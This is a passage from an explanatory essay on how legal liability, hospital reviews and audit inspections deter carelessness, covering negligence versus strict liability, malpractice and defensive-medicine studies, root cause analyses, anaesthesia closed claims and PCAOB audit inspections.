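This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Of every five roofs that fail without a check, two would have failed anyway, so there is a 60% probability that the missing check caused any given failure. A court that asks whether the missing check more likely than not caused the failure will answer yes each time, and the careless engineer will pay for all five. If the court instead awarded damages in proportion to that probability, the engineer would in effect pay for three, and the check would save $30,000, as it does under strict liability.

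Strict liability is also especially useful when outsiders cannot judge the work, because the court needs to know only how large the harm was and who caused it. In a negligence case, the court must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. Shavell points out that the negligence standard leaves out any kind of care the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Under strict liability, the driver still gains from checking because it makes an accident less likely.

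Strict liability also discourages work that is too dangerous even when done carefully. After the check, a 2% risk remains, which amounts to $20,000 of expected harm. If the job is worth $30,000 to the engineer before paying $20,000 for the check, a careful engineer earns $10,000 under negligence and takes the job. The expected harm exceeds that profit by $10,000, so the job does more damage than good. Under strict liability the engineer would have to pay for the harm and would turn the job down.

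US law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Strict liability brings more claims, because victims can sue even when the work was careful, but each claim is simpler to decide. Shavell sees no general reason to expect either rule to be cheaper to run. Strict liability would also simplify medical cases less than it seems to, because a court would still have to separate the harm done by the treatment from the harm done by the illness.

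### Multiplying damages

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a company that secretly dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple of the harm, while one that causes a similar harm in plain sight should pay only for the harm itself, because its victims will probably sue. Under existing US law, courts give more weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is than to the chance of escaping liability.

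Malpractice fits the condition well, since only a few percent of negligently injured patients file a claim. If 2% did and all of them won, the multiplier would be 50. In the study of 1,452 claims, the average payment for an injury caused by error would rise from about $520,000 to $26 million. Few doctors could pay that, and a doctor wrongly held liable would owe the same amount.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, objects that multiplying damages by ten when 10% of harms lead to payment is correct only if that probability stays at 10% however people behave. Courts are usually more likely to punish bad conduct than borderline conduct. Taking more care then reduces the damages a defendant can expect to pay in two ways, by making harm less likely and by making a finding of liability less likely if harm occurs. A defendant who takes both into account may be too careful.

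Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, work this out for vague standards such as "reasonable care". In their model, x measures how risky the conduct is, L(x) is the harm it causes on average, and F(x) is the probability that a court will find it too risky. The defendant expects to pay F(x) × L(x). If x* is the level of risk that is best for society, the defendant will be too careful when

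F′(x*) × L(x*) > (1 − F(x*)) × L′(x*)

The primes mean the rate at which each quantity rises with risk. The left side is the defendant's gain from a lower chance of liability for each small reduction in risk. The right side is the part of the avoided harm that the defendant would not have paid for. When the right side is larger, the defendant takes too little care.

Suppose the engineer has bought the check and considers a second one for $8,000, which would cut the risk of failure from 2% to 1.5%. It would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm, so it isn't worth buying. But nobody knows how many checks a court will demand. If the chance of being held liable after a failure is 50% with one check and 10% with two, the second check cuts the engineer's expected damages by $8,500, from $10,000 to $1,500, so the engineer buys it. Doubling damages because half of all failures go unpunished would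 strengthen this incentive to buy too many checks. To make the engineer's saving match the $5,000 of prevented harm, the court would have to cut damages to 59% of the loss.

The effect depends on extra care changing the verdict. In the malpractice study, patients in close cases received money almost as often when the reviewer leaned against finding an error as when they leaned towards finding one. If courts and insurers are that hard to predict, slightly more care gives a doctor near the borderline little extra legal protection, and vagueness may lead doctors to take too little care.

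The danger of excessive care also disappears in Calfee and Craswell's model if defendants pay only for the additional harm their carelessness caused. Proportional damages for a lost chance work in much this way. A doctor who falls just short of the standard then owes very little, so doctors have no large payment to avoid by taking extra precautions. Too little care remains a problem, because some careless doctors still pay nothing.

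### Defendants who cannot pay and insurers who do

Someone with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

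Negligence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every failure led to payment, buying the roof check would cut the expected payments of an engineer with $500,000 by $25,000 under negligence. Under strict liability it would cut them by only $15,000, which is less than the check costs, so the engineer would buy it only under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that strict liability can instead lead to more care when care requires money rather than effort. One reason is that when people who may go bankrupt spend money on precautions, part of it is money that victims could otherwise have collected.

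Insurance can provide the missing money, but judgment-proof people have little reason to buy it. If the engineer with $2 million bought $20 million of cover, 90% of the premium would pay for damages that the engineer couldn't have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*). If the insurer knows whether the engineer did the roof check, it can lower the premium by the $30,000 it expects the check to save. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the engineer gains nothing from the check.

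An insurer can fairly easily confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators. Expert judgment, like training, is usually hard to assess. If a client can't tell good advice from bad, the insurer may not be able to either, and may have to set premiums by the adviser's speciality and location.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing in 2015 for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that most doctors have malpractice insurance and that a doctor's own claims don't typically affect the premium. Careless doctors therefore rarely pay for their mistakes, even when courts correctly hold them liable.

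Being sued still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites figures showing that 31% of US doctors have been sued during their careers, and that more than 70% of those suits led to no payment. Careful doctors go through this too if a patient sues them, so the fear of a suit is a poorly targeted penalty.

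The law can also hold someone richer liable, such as the engineers' employer, which has more to lose and can insist on the check. Shavell's survey also considers a tax equal to the expected harm. The engineer with $2 million could easily pay this tax, which would be $50,000 for each unchecked roof and $20,000 for each checked one. The tax would work even if the owners never sued, but the government would have to know the risk in advance.

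### When rules set beforehand work better

If the government knows that much, it could simply require the check. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between such a rule and liability depends on whether the authorities or the professionals know more about the risk, whether defendants could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

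For the roof, the low chance of payment and the engineer's limited assets are both reasons to prefer a rule. A regulator can also easily verify that a second engineer signed the calculations. It is harder to know whether the check works. A regulator can learn this from experience with thousands of ordinary roofs, but for a new kind of structure it may have to rely on the same engineers it wants to regulate. It might then require a useless check or miss a valuable one.

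Liability has a cost advantage over regulation because courts act only after harm. Shavell (2012) argues that courts can therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators, who have to monitor compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. If engineers design 1,000 roofs and check them all, about 20 will fail. A court would look at no more than those 20, while a regulator would have to visit all 1,000 projects or inspect a sample.

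*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators know too little about each risk and that some defendants escape suits or can't pay. Using both regulation and liability is then generally better than using either alone, because a rule can enforce some minimum of care while liability gives people who can pay a reason to do more. Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability, because the risk of lawsuits can discourage useful innovation. That is sensible only if the standard is good, since the company would have less reason to deal with dangers the regulator had overlooked.

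### Does greater liability make patients safer?

Economists can test the theory in medicine because US states differ in how much liability doctors face. Some have passed "tort reforms", laws that limit suits or payments. The most studied are caps on damages for pain and suffering, which do not limit compensation for lost earnings or medical bills. If the threat of damages makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

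*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 US studies of this kind, published or circulated between 1990 and 2019. The studies measured liability through tort reforms, insurance premiums, the number and size of payments, or doctors' own records of claims. They compared these measures with outcomes such as deaths, readmissions and birth injuries. The reviewers left out caesarean sections and most diagnostic tests, because more of these doesn't necessarily mean better care.

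| Results measured | Studies | No evidence that more liability improved care | Limited or partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Even the "limited" column sometimes overstates the support for deterrence, and it groups together studies with very different results. One of its childbirth studies tested 56 statistical models and found a significant effect in two, when chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold. Another study in the column found significant effects in 13 of 24 models.

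*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published alongside the review, warned that combining such different measures may have made an effect harder to see. Some of the legal changes were minor, and doctors often know little about how their liability compares with that of doctors elsewhere. The review's table also counts Frakes and Jena as finding no deterrent effect on childbirth care from tort reforms, although they found better care after states raised the standard doctors had to meet.

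Deaths are also a rather insensitive measure of carelessness. In Hayward and Hofer's study of veterans' hospitals, reviewers rated 6% of deaths as probably or definitely preventable. If weaker liability increased such deaths by a tenth, total deaths would rise by only 0.6%. Such a small rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in most studies, even though it would mean many more avoidable deaths across the country.

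### Defensive medicine

Doctors may respond to the threat of a lawsuit in ways that protect them without helping patients, which economists call defensive medicine. "Positive" defensive medicine is ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being accused of doing too little. "Negative" defensive medicine is avoiding risky procedures or patients, including some patients the procedure would have helped. A defensive test can still occasionally find a problem, so the line between defensive medicine and useful caution isn't sharp.

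Doctors report in surveys that they do both, but they may exaggerate because they dislike being sued. The US military provides better evidence. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their families can. Either group can sue over care at civilian hospitals under contract with the military.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate what happens when doctors face no liability at all. The data covered hospital care for a population of nearly 12 million between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, the US economics institute that first circulated the study. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways, the researchers used the families as a control group. For example, if civilian hospitals spent 8% more than military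 ones on active-duty patients but only 3% more on families, the five-percentage-point difference would be the estimated effect of being able to sue.

They also studied the closure of military hospitals. The closures sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue, and this change was unrelated to their health. Both methods showed that hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no measurable harm to these patients in deaths, readmissions or other outcomes.

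This is fairly good evidence that some of the extra tests were of little use, though Frakes and Gruber call the finding on spending "suggestive". Active-duty patients are younger and healthier than most hospital patients, so skipping a test may be less dangerous for them. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, and a doctor paid for each test might keep ordering tests even without the fear of being sued.

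The threat of a suit doesn't always lead to more treatment. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber later found caesarean sections were more common among mothers who could not sue. A caesarean carries its own risks, so liability may have made doctors more reluctant to perform one. Studies of damage caps have also had mixed results. In a 2023 study, Cano-Urbina and Montanera found that after caps were introduced, caesareans became less common among women who had received timely prenatal care but more common among those who had received it late or not at all.

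### Five states that capped damages

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best evidence that liability protects patients. It studies Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. It measures harm using Patient Safety Indicators rather than deaths alone. A US government agency developed these indicators to search hospital billing records for potentially preventable complications, such as accidental punctures during surgery and wounds that reopen afterwards.

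After the caps, preventable complications became more common relative to states that had not introduced them. Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version of the study that used 26 states for comparison, reported an increase of 10–15% across a broad range of injuries. A complication that had affected 100 in every 10,000 patients would affect 110 to 115. Deaths did not measurably increase. Zabinski and Black thought that hospitals made more mistakes after the caps, but usually not ones serious enough to kill.

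They also found that care got worse gradually. This could explain why studies of the first years after a reform found no effect, since hospitals may keep their existing safety routines for a while but invest less in new ones. Their explanation is plausible, and the data cover a very large number of patients. But only five states changed their laws, and other changes in health care or regulation there could have caused the rise, as the researchers acknowledge. Billing records also miss many injuries, and hospitals may change how they record complications.

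Engstrom found it somewhat surprising that patient safety got worse at all. Few injured patients sue, insurers pay most of the damages, and a cap removes only part of them, so in theory the response should be small at most. Hospitals may have responded more than individual doctors, because a hospital faces many claims and can save money by preventing them, but the published results don't establish whether they did.

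Courtemanche and Garuccio reach the opposite conclusion about caps in the most comprehensive recent review, which covers more than 100 findings on tort reform. They conclude that caps reduce the volume of some kinds of care and increase the number of doctors without making patients worse off. They take the reduction in care without harm to patients as evidence that some of the earlier care was defensive.

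Their evidence on safety is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Outside childbirth, two of the stronger studies of caps found fewer accidental deaths, but another found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and Zabinski and Black found more injuries. Most of the rest found no clear effect, which the reviewers acknowledge can mean either that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. They note that few of the older studies correct for a recently discovered bias, which can arise when states adopt a law at different times and its effects vary. A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association supported the review, and hospitals have an interest in limiting liability, though the reviewers state that the views are their own.

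### Comparing less liability with none

Almost all of these studies compare more liability with less. Mello and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show what care would be like without liability. The difference between two states may also seem very small to a doctor. If 2% of negligently injured patients win damages, a $1 million injury costs $20,000 on average. A cap that cuts awards by a quarter lowers this to $15,000, and the insurer keeps most of the saving. A study that finds no effect of the cap can't show whether doctors ignore liability altogether or only ignore a $5,000 change in their insurer's costs.

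In military hospitals, complete immunity from malpractice suits was associated with 22% less diagnostic testing, but studies of damage caps disagree about whether testing rises or falls. Someone who read only the cap studies might conclude that fear of suits has no consistent effect on testing.

Mistaken beliefs about the law can also hide an effect. If doctors in a state with few suits fear being sued as much as doctors in a state with many, their care will look the same even if that fear changes how all of them practise.

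The military study comes closest to a comparison with no liability, but it may understate the effect of the law. The same doctors also treat soldiers' families, who can sue, so they may follow one routine for everyone. They also trained in a profession that liability had already shaped. None of the studies tests the large multiplied penalties that the theory recommends for harms that usually go unpunished.

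## Reviewing deaths and incidents inside hospitals

Hospitals review their own deaths and complications mainly to learn from them. In the 1910s, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman proposed that every hospital follow every patient until it knew whether the treatment had worked and, if it hadn't, ask why. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes his system, in which each patient had a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis behind the treatment, the treatment plan, any complications and the diagnosis at discharge. Staff added the result every year until it was settled. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would read the cards, pick out the disappointing results and decide what had caused them.

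Codman listed seven possible causes of a bad result. Some pointed to the surgeon or the hospital, such as a lack of skill, poor judgment, a wrong diagnosis or poor equipment. The others were an incurable disease, a patient who couldn't cooperate, and an accident that nobody knew how to prevent. A bad result therefore prompted a review but didn't prove that anyone was at fault. The yearly follow-up could also reveal harm in patients who had gone home and never complained. According to The Hospital's *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a favourable British review of Codman's book, a chief surgeon could read the week's cards for 50 to 100 beds in an hour. Tracing the patients each year must have taken much longer.

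Codman's colleagues in Boston were less impressed. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital in protest against promotion by seniority. The day he heard that the hospital had accepted his resignation, he applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than those of other surgeons. The next year, while chairing a medical society meeting, he unveiled a cartoon that showed wealthy Bostonians as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors. In the cartoon, the hospital's trustees wondered whether to admit that some operations were unnecessary. Codman lost friends, his teaching post at Harvard and part of his income.

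Codman still had his own small hospital, where he treated 337 patients in the first few years and published the results, including his mistakes. According to The Hospital, no other hospital was known to have done this for every patient. But other doctors rarely referred patients to him, and on average at least half the beds were empty. His manner clearly made matters worse, but surgeons also had a more practical reason to resist. Codman wanted to use the same cards to learn from failures and to decide whom to promote, so a surgeon who recorded a failure honestly could damage his own career.

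Some 70 years later, according to *E.A. Codman and the Rhetoric of Battle* (1989), the average health care provider still worked as if Codman had never lived. Hospitals had instead adopted a more limited review, in which doctors meet to discuss a few selected cases.

### Morbidity and mortality conferences

At a morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference, clinicians discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. US training programmes for specialists have had to hold some form of case review since 1983. The conferences have no standard format, but *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) describes the usual steps.

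Staff may email complications to a colleague or enter them in a register, and a senior clinician then picks severe or instructive cases to review. A doctor who treated the patient, often a trainee, presents the case, sometimes with the relevant research and the department's own complication rates. People who were there know the details best, but they may feel ashamed, and a trainee may be reluctant to criticise a senior surgeon in the audience.

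The audience then discusses what went wrong. A good moderator keeps them from simply concluding that a colleague should be more careful next time, and asks what would make that easier. Finally, the group writes down who will change what and by when, and checks at a later meeting whether they did it. Departments often neglect this last step and go straight to the next case.

For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained doctors to observe these conferences at four US teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001.

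| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases presented | 100 | 232 |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused the adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Share of these errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Share of these errors that the group traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

Internal medicine conferences spent 34 minutes on each case and surgical conferences spent 12. But invited speakers took up much of the time in internal medicine, which left the audience about five minutes for discussion, compared with four in surgery. Across 100 internal medicine cases, the doctors openly discussed ten harmful errors. Surgeons discussed such errors more often, perhaps partly because it is easier to connect a complication with an operation than with weeks of drug treatment. In both specialties, the doctors leading the conference rarely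 said outright that they were discussing an error, and rarely admitted one of their own.

These figures are old. UCSF (2003), the university where some of the researchers worked, quoted a colleague who thought hospitals had already made many of the changes the researchers wanted. It is still uncertain whether conferences make patients safer, and de Vos and colleagues found no definitive evidence that they do.

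Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, examined 16 studies of how to run the conferences, 13 of which surveyed organisers or participants. They excluded studies of patients' outcomes. They note that deaths and complications fell in some earlier controlled studies, but consider the methods too weak to support firm recommendations. More recent work also leaves out patients' outcomes. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference using a standardized reporting tool*, tested whether a template improved the presentations, and a French study summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *From reporting to improving* (2024) looked at staff attitudes.

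The most encouraging results come from conferences that include nurses, anaesthetists and other members of the surgical team. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, found seven studies of such conferences. At one hospital, a nurse made sure the agreed changes happened, and the hospital's heart surgery rating rose from one star to three. But the conferences were part of a larger improvement project, and a hospital with the lowest rating can easily improve for other reasons. None of the seven studies had a control group.

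*Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training* (Michel, Bui-Xuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial in Lyon designed to provide better evidence. The trial would divide 15 wards into three groups, all of which would hold conferences. One group would also circulate the conclusions to all staff, and another would re-enact the cases on the ward with a patient simulator or a staged conversation. The researchers expected data on about 120,000 hospital stays, but calculated that they could reliably detect a fall in adverse events only if it was at least 44%, because there were only 15 wards and patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. The trial could therefore miss a smaller but worthwhile improvement. And because every ward holds conferences, it can't show whether conferences are better than none.

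Each week, surgeons in Leiden now review all the patients who went home the week before, including those who did well, and look ahead to the following week's patients. This is closer to Codman's plan than a meeting about a few disasters is. It may also reduce hindsight bias, because staff see how often similar decisions turn out well, but each case gets less time.

### How a root cause analysis works

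A root cause analysis (RCA) examines one incident in much greater depth. For example, a nurse might seriously harm a patient by giving them a drug meant for someone with a similar name in the same room. In *The problem with '5 whys'*, Card (2016) uses a medication error of this kind to show how much an investigation can miss.

Accreditors and many US states require hospitals to carry out a root cause analysis (RCA) after certain serious events. The hospital appoints a team to do it. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State, where a typical team had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team had 30 to 60 days to do the analysis. It met once or twice, usually interviewed the people concerned, and settled the rest by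 email and telephone. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) cites estimates of 20 to 90 hours of staff time per RCA.

The team first builds a timeline from the patient's notes, the staff rota and the interviews. In the medication case, the team would establish who prepared the drug, which patient it was for, and what the nurse checked before giving it.

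It then looks for the conditions that made the error possible. Many hospitals use the "five whys", a technique from Toyota's car factories in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause. For example, the nurse didn't check the patient's wristband because there wasn't one. There wasn't one because the ward's printer had broken when a label jammed, and the label had jammed because the printer was badly designed.

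Another team could ask why two patients with similar names shared a room. Nobody had moved them because norovirus had left the ward short of nurses. The virus had spread because staff skipped time-consuming hygiene measures, as getting the job done was the ward's priority. Both explanations are reasonable, but one team would buy a new printer and the other would try to change how the ward works. Card's full diagram of the incident contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 separate paths, so a team that follows only one path misses nearly all of them.

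The deepest cause isn't always the best one to fix, either. Teams can rank possible actions by how much they still depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Action | What still has to go right | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Remind nurses to check wristbands | Every nurse remembers, even on a busy shift | Weak |
| Train temporary staff to identify patients | Staff remember and follow the training | Weak |
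| Buy a more reliable printer | The nurse looks at the wristband | Moderate |
| Require a wristband scan before anyone can give the drug | The scanner works and staff don't bypass it | Strong |

The last step is to follow up on whether staff carried out the actions and whether the risk has fallen. Wu and colleagues observe that hospitals rarely establish whether the risk has fallen. A single hospital would often struggle to do so. If it averages one such serious error every two years, there is a 22% chance that it will have none in the next three years even if the new measures are useless.

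### What root cause analyses achieve

Kellogg and colleagues read 302 RCAs that the New York hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. A team could conclude that the standard of care had been met and no action was needed. That is a sensible answer to a question about blame, but it doesn't help the next patient. Those 106 reports averaged 4.7 solutions each. Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by process changes at 19.6% and reminders of existing policy at 15.2%.

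In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient although staff had followed the procedure for counting sponges. The RCA team decided that the "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed reminding staff of the policy again at meetings. Surgeons at the hospital continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, despite an RCA each time. The RCAs may still have had some effect, since the hospital performed 35,000 operations a year and might have had even more such accidents without them. But it is hard to see how another reminder would have helped much. A review of 214 RCA reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals also found that only a minority of the recommendations were strong.

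*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. An assistant had brought the wrong lens into the operating room, and the surgeon had brought the right one. After a root cause analysis, the hospital made surgeons personally responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, another patient received a wrong lens that the surgeon had chosen.

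These solutions are weak partly for practical reasons. Peerally and colleagues point out that hospitals usually give the job to local staff, whereas aviation and other high-risk industries use professional accident investigators. The team has a deadline and may treat the finished report as the goal. It must also keep working with the people it investigates, and may stop at a cause that everyone finds convenient. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

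A hospital may also lack the power to fix the real problem. Wu and colleagues describe a nurse who connected a pain-relief drug to a patient's vein instead of the space around the spinal cord. The RCA team saw that the tubing's design made the mistake easy, but thought changing it was beyond its remit, so it recommended more training. A US database had received 1,600 reports of the same mix-up since 1999. Hospitals could investigate every one and still leave in place a hazard that a manufacturer could remove by making connectors that don't fit the wrong tube. Someone would have to combine the reports and have enough influence over the manufacturer to get the design changed. The US veterans' health system can do this to some extent, because a national centre reads RCAs from all its hospitals, but the centre issued only a handful of alerts a year.

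There is little direct evidence on whether RCAs reduce harm. Percarpio and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008 and found no controlled trials, and Kellogg and colleagues knew of none in 2017. The most favourable result comes from a 2013 study of veterans' hospitals, summarised by PSNet. Hospitals that carried out fewer than four RCAs had more adverse events than those that carried out more. The RCAs may have helped, but well-run hospitals may be both safer and more willing to investigate.

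### England's alternative to routine investigation

England has largely given up routine RCA. Hospitals previously had to investigate every "serious incident", normally within 60 days. In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which hospitals adopted over about the next two years. Each hospital now uses its own pattern of incidents to decide which kinds deserve a full investigation. It can handle others with a short team discussion or a review of several similar cases. Some events still require an investigation, including deaths that probably resulted from problems in care.

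The investigators don't decide who was to blame or whether the harm was preventable, which seems wise because reviewers are so inconsistent about preventability. The framework also frees time for carrying out improvements by letting a hospital that has already investigated ten falls skip the eleventh, which would probably teach it little. But a hospital may choose problems that are easy to solve, or miss a new danger because the first case looks minor.

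It is difficult to measure whether the change has made patients safer, because hospitals all switched at about the same time, leaving no good comparison group. England also replaced its national incident reporting system during those years, so a rise or fall in reports may reflect only the new system. A useful evaluation would have to measure injuries independently of those reports, for example by searching patients' records, and check whether hospitals now choose stronger solutions.

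### Keeping reviews confidential

Staff may speak more openly if a patient's lawyer can't use their words in court. Most US states therefore give hospital peer review some legal privilege, so courts can't normally force a hospital to hand over its review records. A 2005 federal law also protects analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations.

Privilege covers the review but not the underlying facts. After the medication error, the patient's lawyer could obtain the hospital notes and question the nurse under oath about what she did. The lawyer usually couldn't see the report in which the nurse's colleagues explained that the printer had been broken for a week and that two earlier patients had nearly received the wrong drug. The patient would have to pay an expert to reconstruct what the hospital already knew, and might never learn of the earlier cases.

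It is hard to say how much privilege increases candour. Staff who keep quiet for fear of being sued may be just as afraid of their manager or colleagues, and privilege does not address those fears. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice poor reviews. Kellogg and colleagues could study the weak solutions at the New York hospital only because its leaders let them read the reports.

Jurisdictions differ in how much information about hospital incidents they disclose. Florida's voters chose in 2004 to give patients access to records of adverse incidents. In England, hospitals must by law tell patients about serious harm, but a national investigation body created in 2023 publishes its conclusions and generally keeps witnesses' statements confidential. The English arrangement seems a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can at least judge the conclusions and other hospitals can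 use them. Peerally and colleagues also want investigators, who try to prevent the next accident, to be more clearly separated from the courts and regulators that hold people responsible.

### Anaesthetists and their closed claims

Anaesthetists also learned from many hospitals at once by studying malpractice claims. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded malpractice insurers to open their files on closed claims, meaning those already settled, decided by a verdict or dropped. Anaesthetists read the medical records, witness statements and expert opinions in each file and recorded the case on a standard form. They could then compare hundreds of disasters of a kind that one anaesthetist might see only once in a career.

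Caplan and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on how injury severity affects anaesthetists' judgments, analysed the first 1,541 claims in 1990. The largest group, with 522 claims, involved breathing problems, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Three problems accounted for about three-quarters of the group: the patient got too little air for reasons that were often unclear, the breathing tube went into the gullet, or the anaesthetist had trouble inserting it. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries.

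Two devices could provide that monitoring. A pulse oximeter, clipped to a finger, estimates the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures exhaled carbon dioxide and shows within a few breaths whether the tube is in the windpipe. The society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before this analysis appeared, and by the early 1990s it required oximetry and a carbon dioxide check of the tube's position.

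This problem was unusually suitable for review for several reasons. There were many similar cases, so the pattern was clear even though individual files were incomplete. A lack of oxygen causes harm within minutes, and many of the patients had been fairly healthy, so the injury was much easier to trace than harm from a late cancer diagnosis. The solution was a device whose use anyone could verify. A professional society could make that device standard across the country, while the RCA team dealing with the badly designed tubing had no power to set a national standard.

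The devices' effect on deaths is less certain than this success story suggests. In 2006, Cheney and colleagues examined 6,894 claims and found that the share involving death or brain damage fell steadily between 1975 and 2000. Use of the monitors in these cases rose from 6% in 1985 to 70% in 1989, but the decline had begun earlier and did not speed up. Breathing problems did become a smaller share of the severe injuries, as one would expect if the monitors worked. Claims files can't show the risk per operation, because they don't record how many patients had an anaesthetic without being harmed.

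The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, so they may have overestimated how many injuries a monitor would have prevented. Moller and colleagues published a randomised trial of about 20,000 patients in 1993, in which oximeters helped anaesthetists detect many more episodes of low oxygen but did not measurably reduce deaths. But fatal anaesthetic accidents are so rare that even this trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

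## Inspecting finished audits without waiting for harm

Most hospital reviews begin because a patient has died or suffered a complication, but a bad audit rarely has such a visible result. An auditor examines a company's accounts and, if they seem fair in all important respects, signs a "clean" opinion. If the accounts are right, a careless auditor signs the same opinion as a careful one, and nobody loses money.

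Suppose auditors carry out 1,000 careless audits, and 20 of the companies have seriously wrong accounts. Checking audits only after harm would miss the other 980, and probably some of the 20 as well, because a company that has exaggerated its profits may later earn enough to cover the gap. A bankruptcy isn't clear evidence of a bad audit, since companies with accurate accounts also fail, and people who know about the failure tend to judge the auditor more harshly.

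US auditing firms used to review each other's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms' audit files instead, whether or not a client is in trouble.

### From selection to public report

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 listed clients. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 firms, 14 of them on the yearly schedule, and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

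At the firms it inspects yearly, the PCAOB picks about three-quarters of the audits it reviews because they look risky. The client may have just bought another company, for example, or may hold assets that are hard to value. The PCAOB chooses most of the rest at random. Inspectors then concentrate on a few parts of each audit, such as revenue or inventory, usually within seven months of the auditor's opinion.

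After the file review and the firm's reply to any written comments, the PCAOB decides what to include in the report. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes the next steps in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The firm receives a draft and has 30 days to dispute it with the board, which can change the findings. After the board approves the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, for a review.

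The public report names the auditing firm but identifies its clients only by letter. The comments, the replies and the draft stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed a finding its inspectors had proposed.

Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reported that inspectors reviewed about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits that each of the largest firms performed a year. An average audit therefore had about a 5% chance of being inspected, and a risky one had a higher chance.

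### Missing evidence and wrong accounts

A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor signed the audit opinion without enough evidence. In one example from the PCAOB's staff, an audit team tested a company's controls partway through the year and then did not check whether they still worked at year-end. In another, the team did not examine how a manager had reviewed the growth and cost forecasts behind an asset's value. The controls may have worked all year and the forecasts may have been sensible, but the auditor had too little evidence to conclude that.

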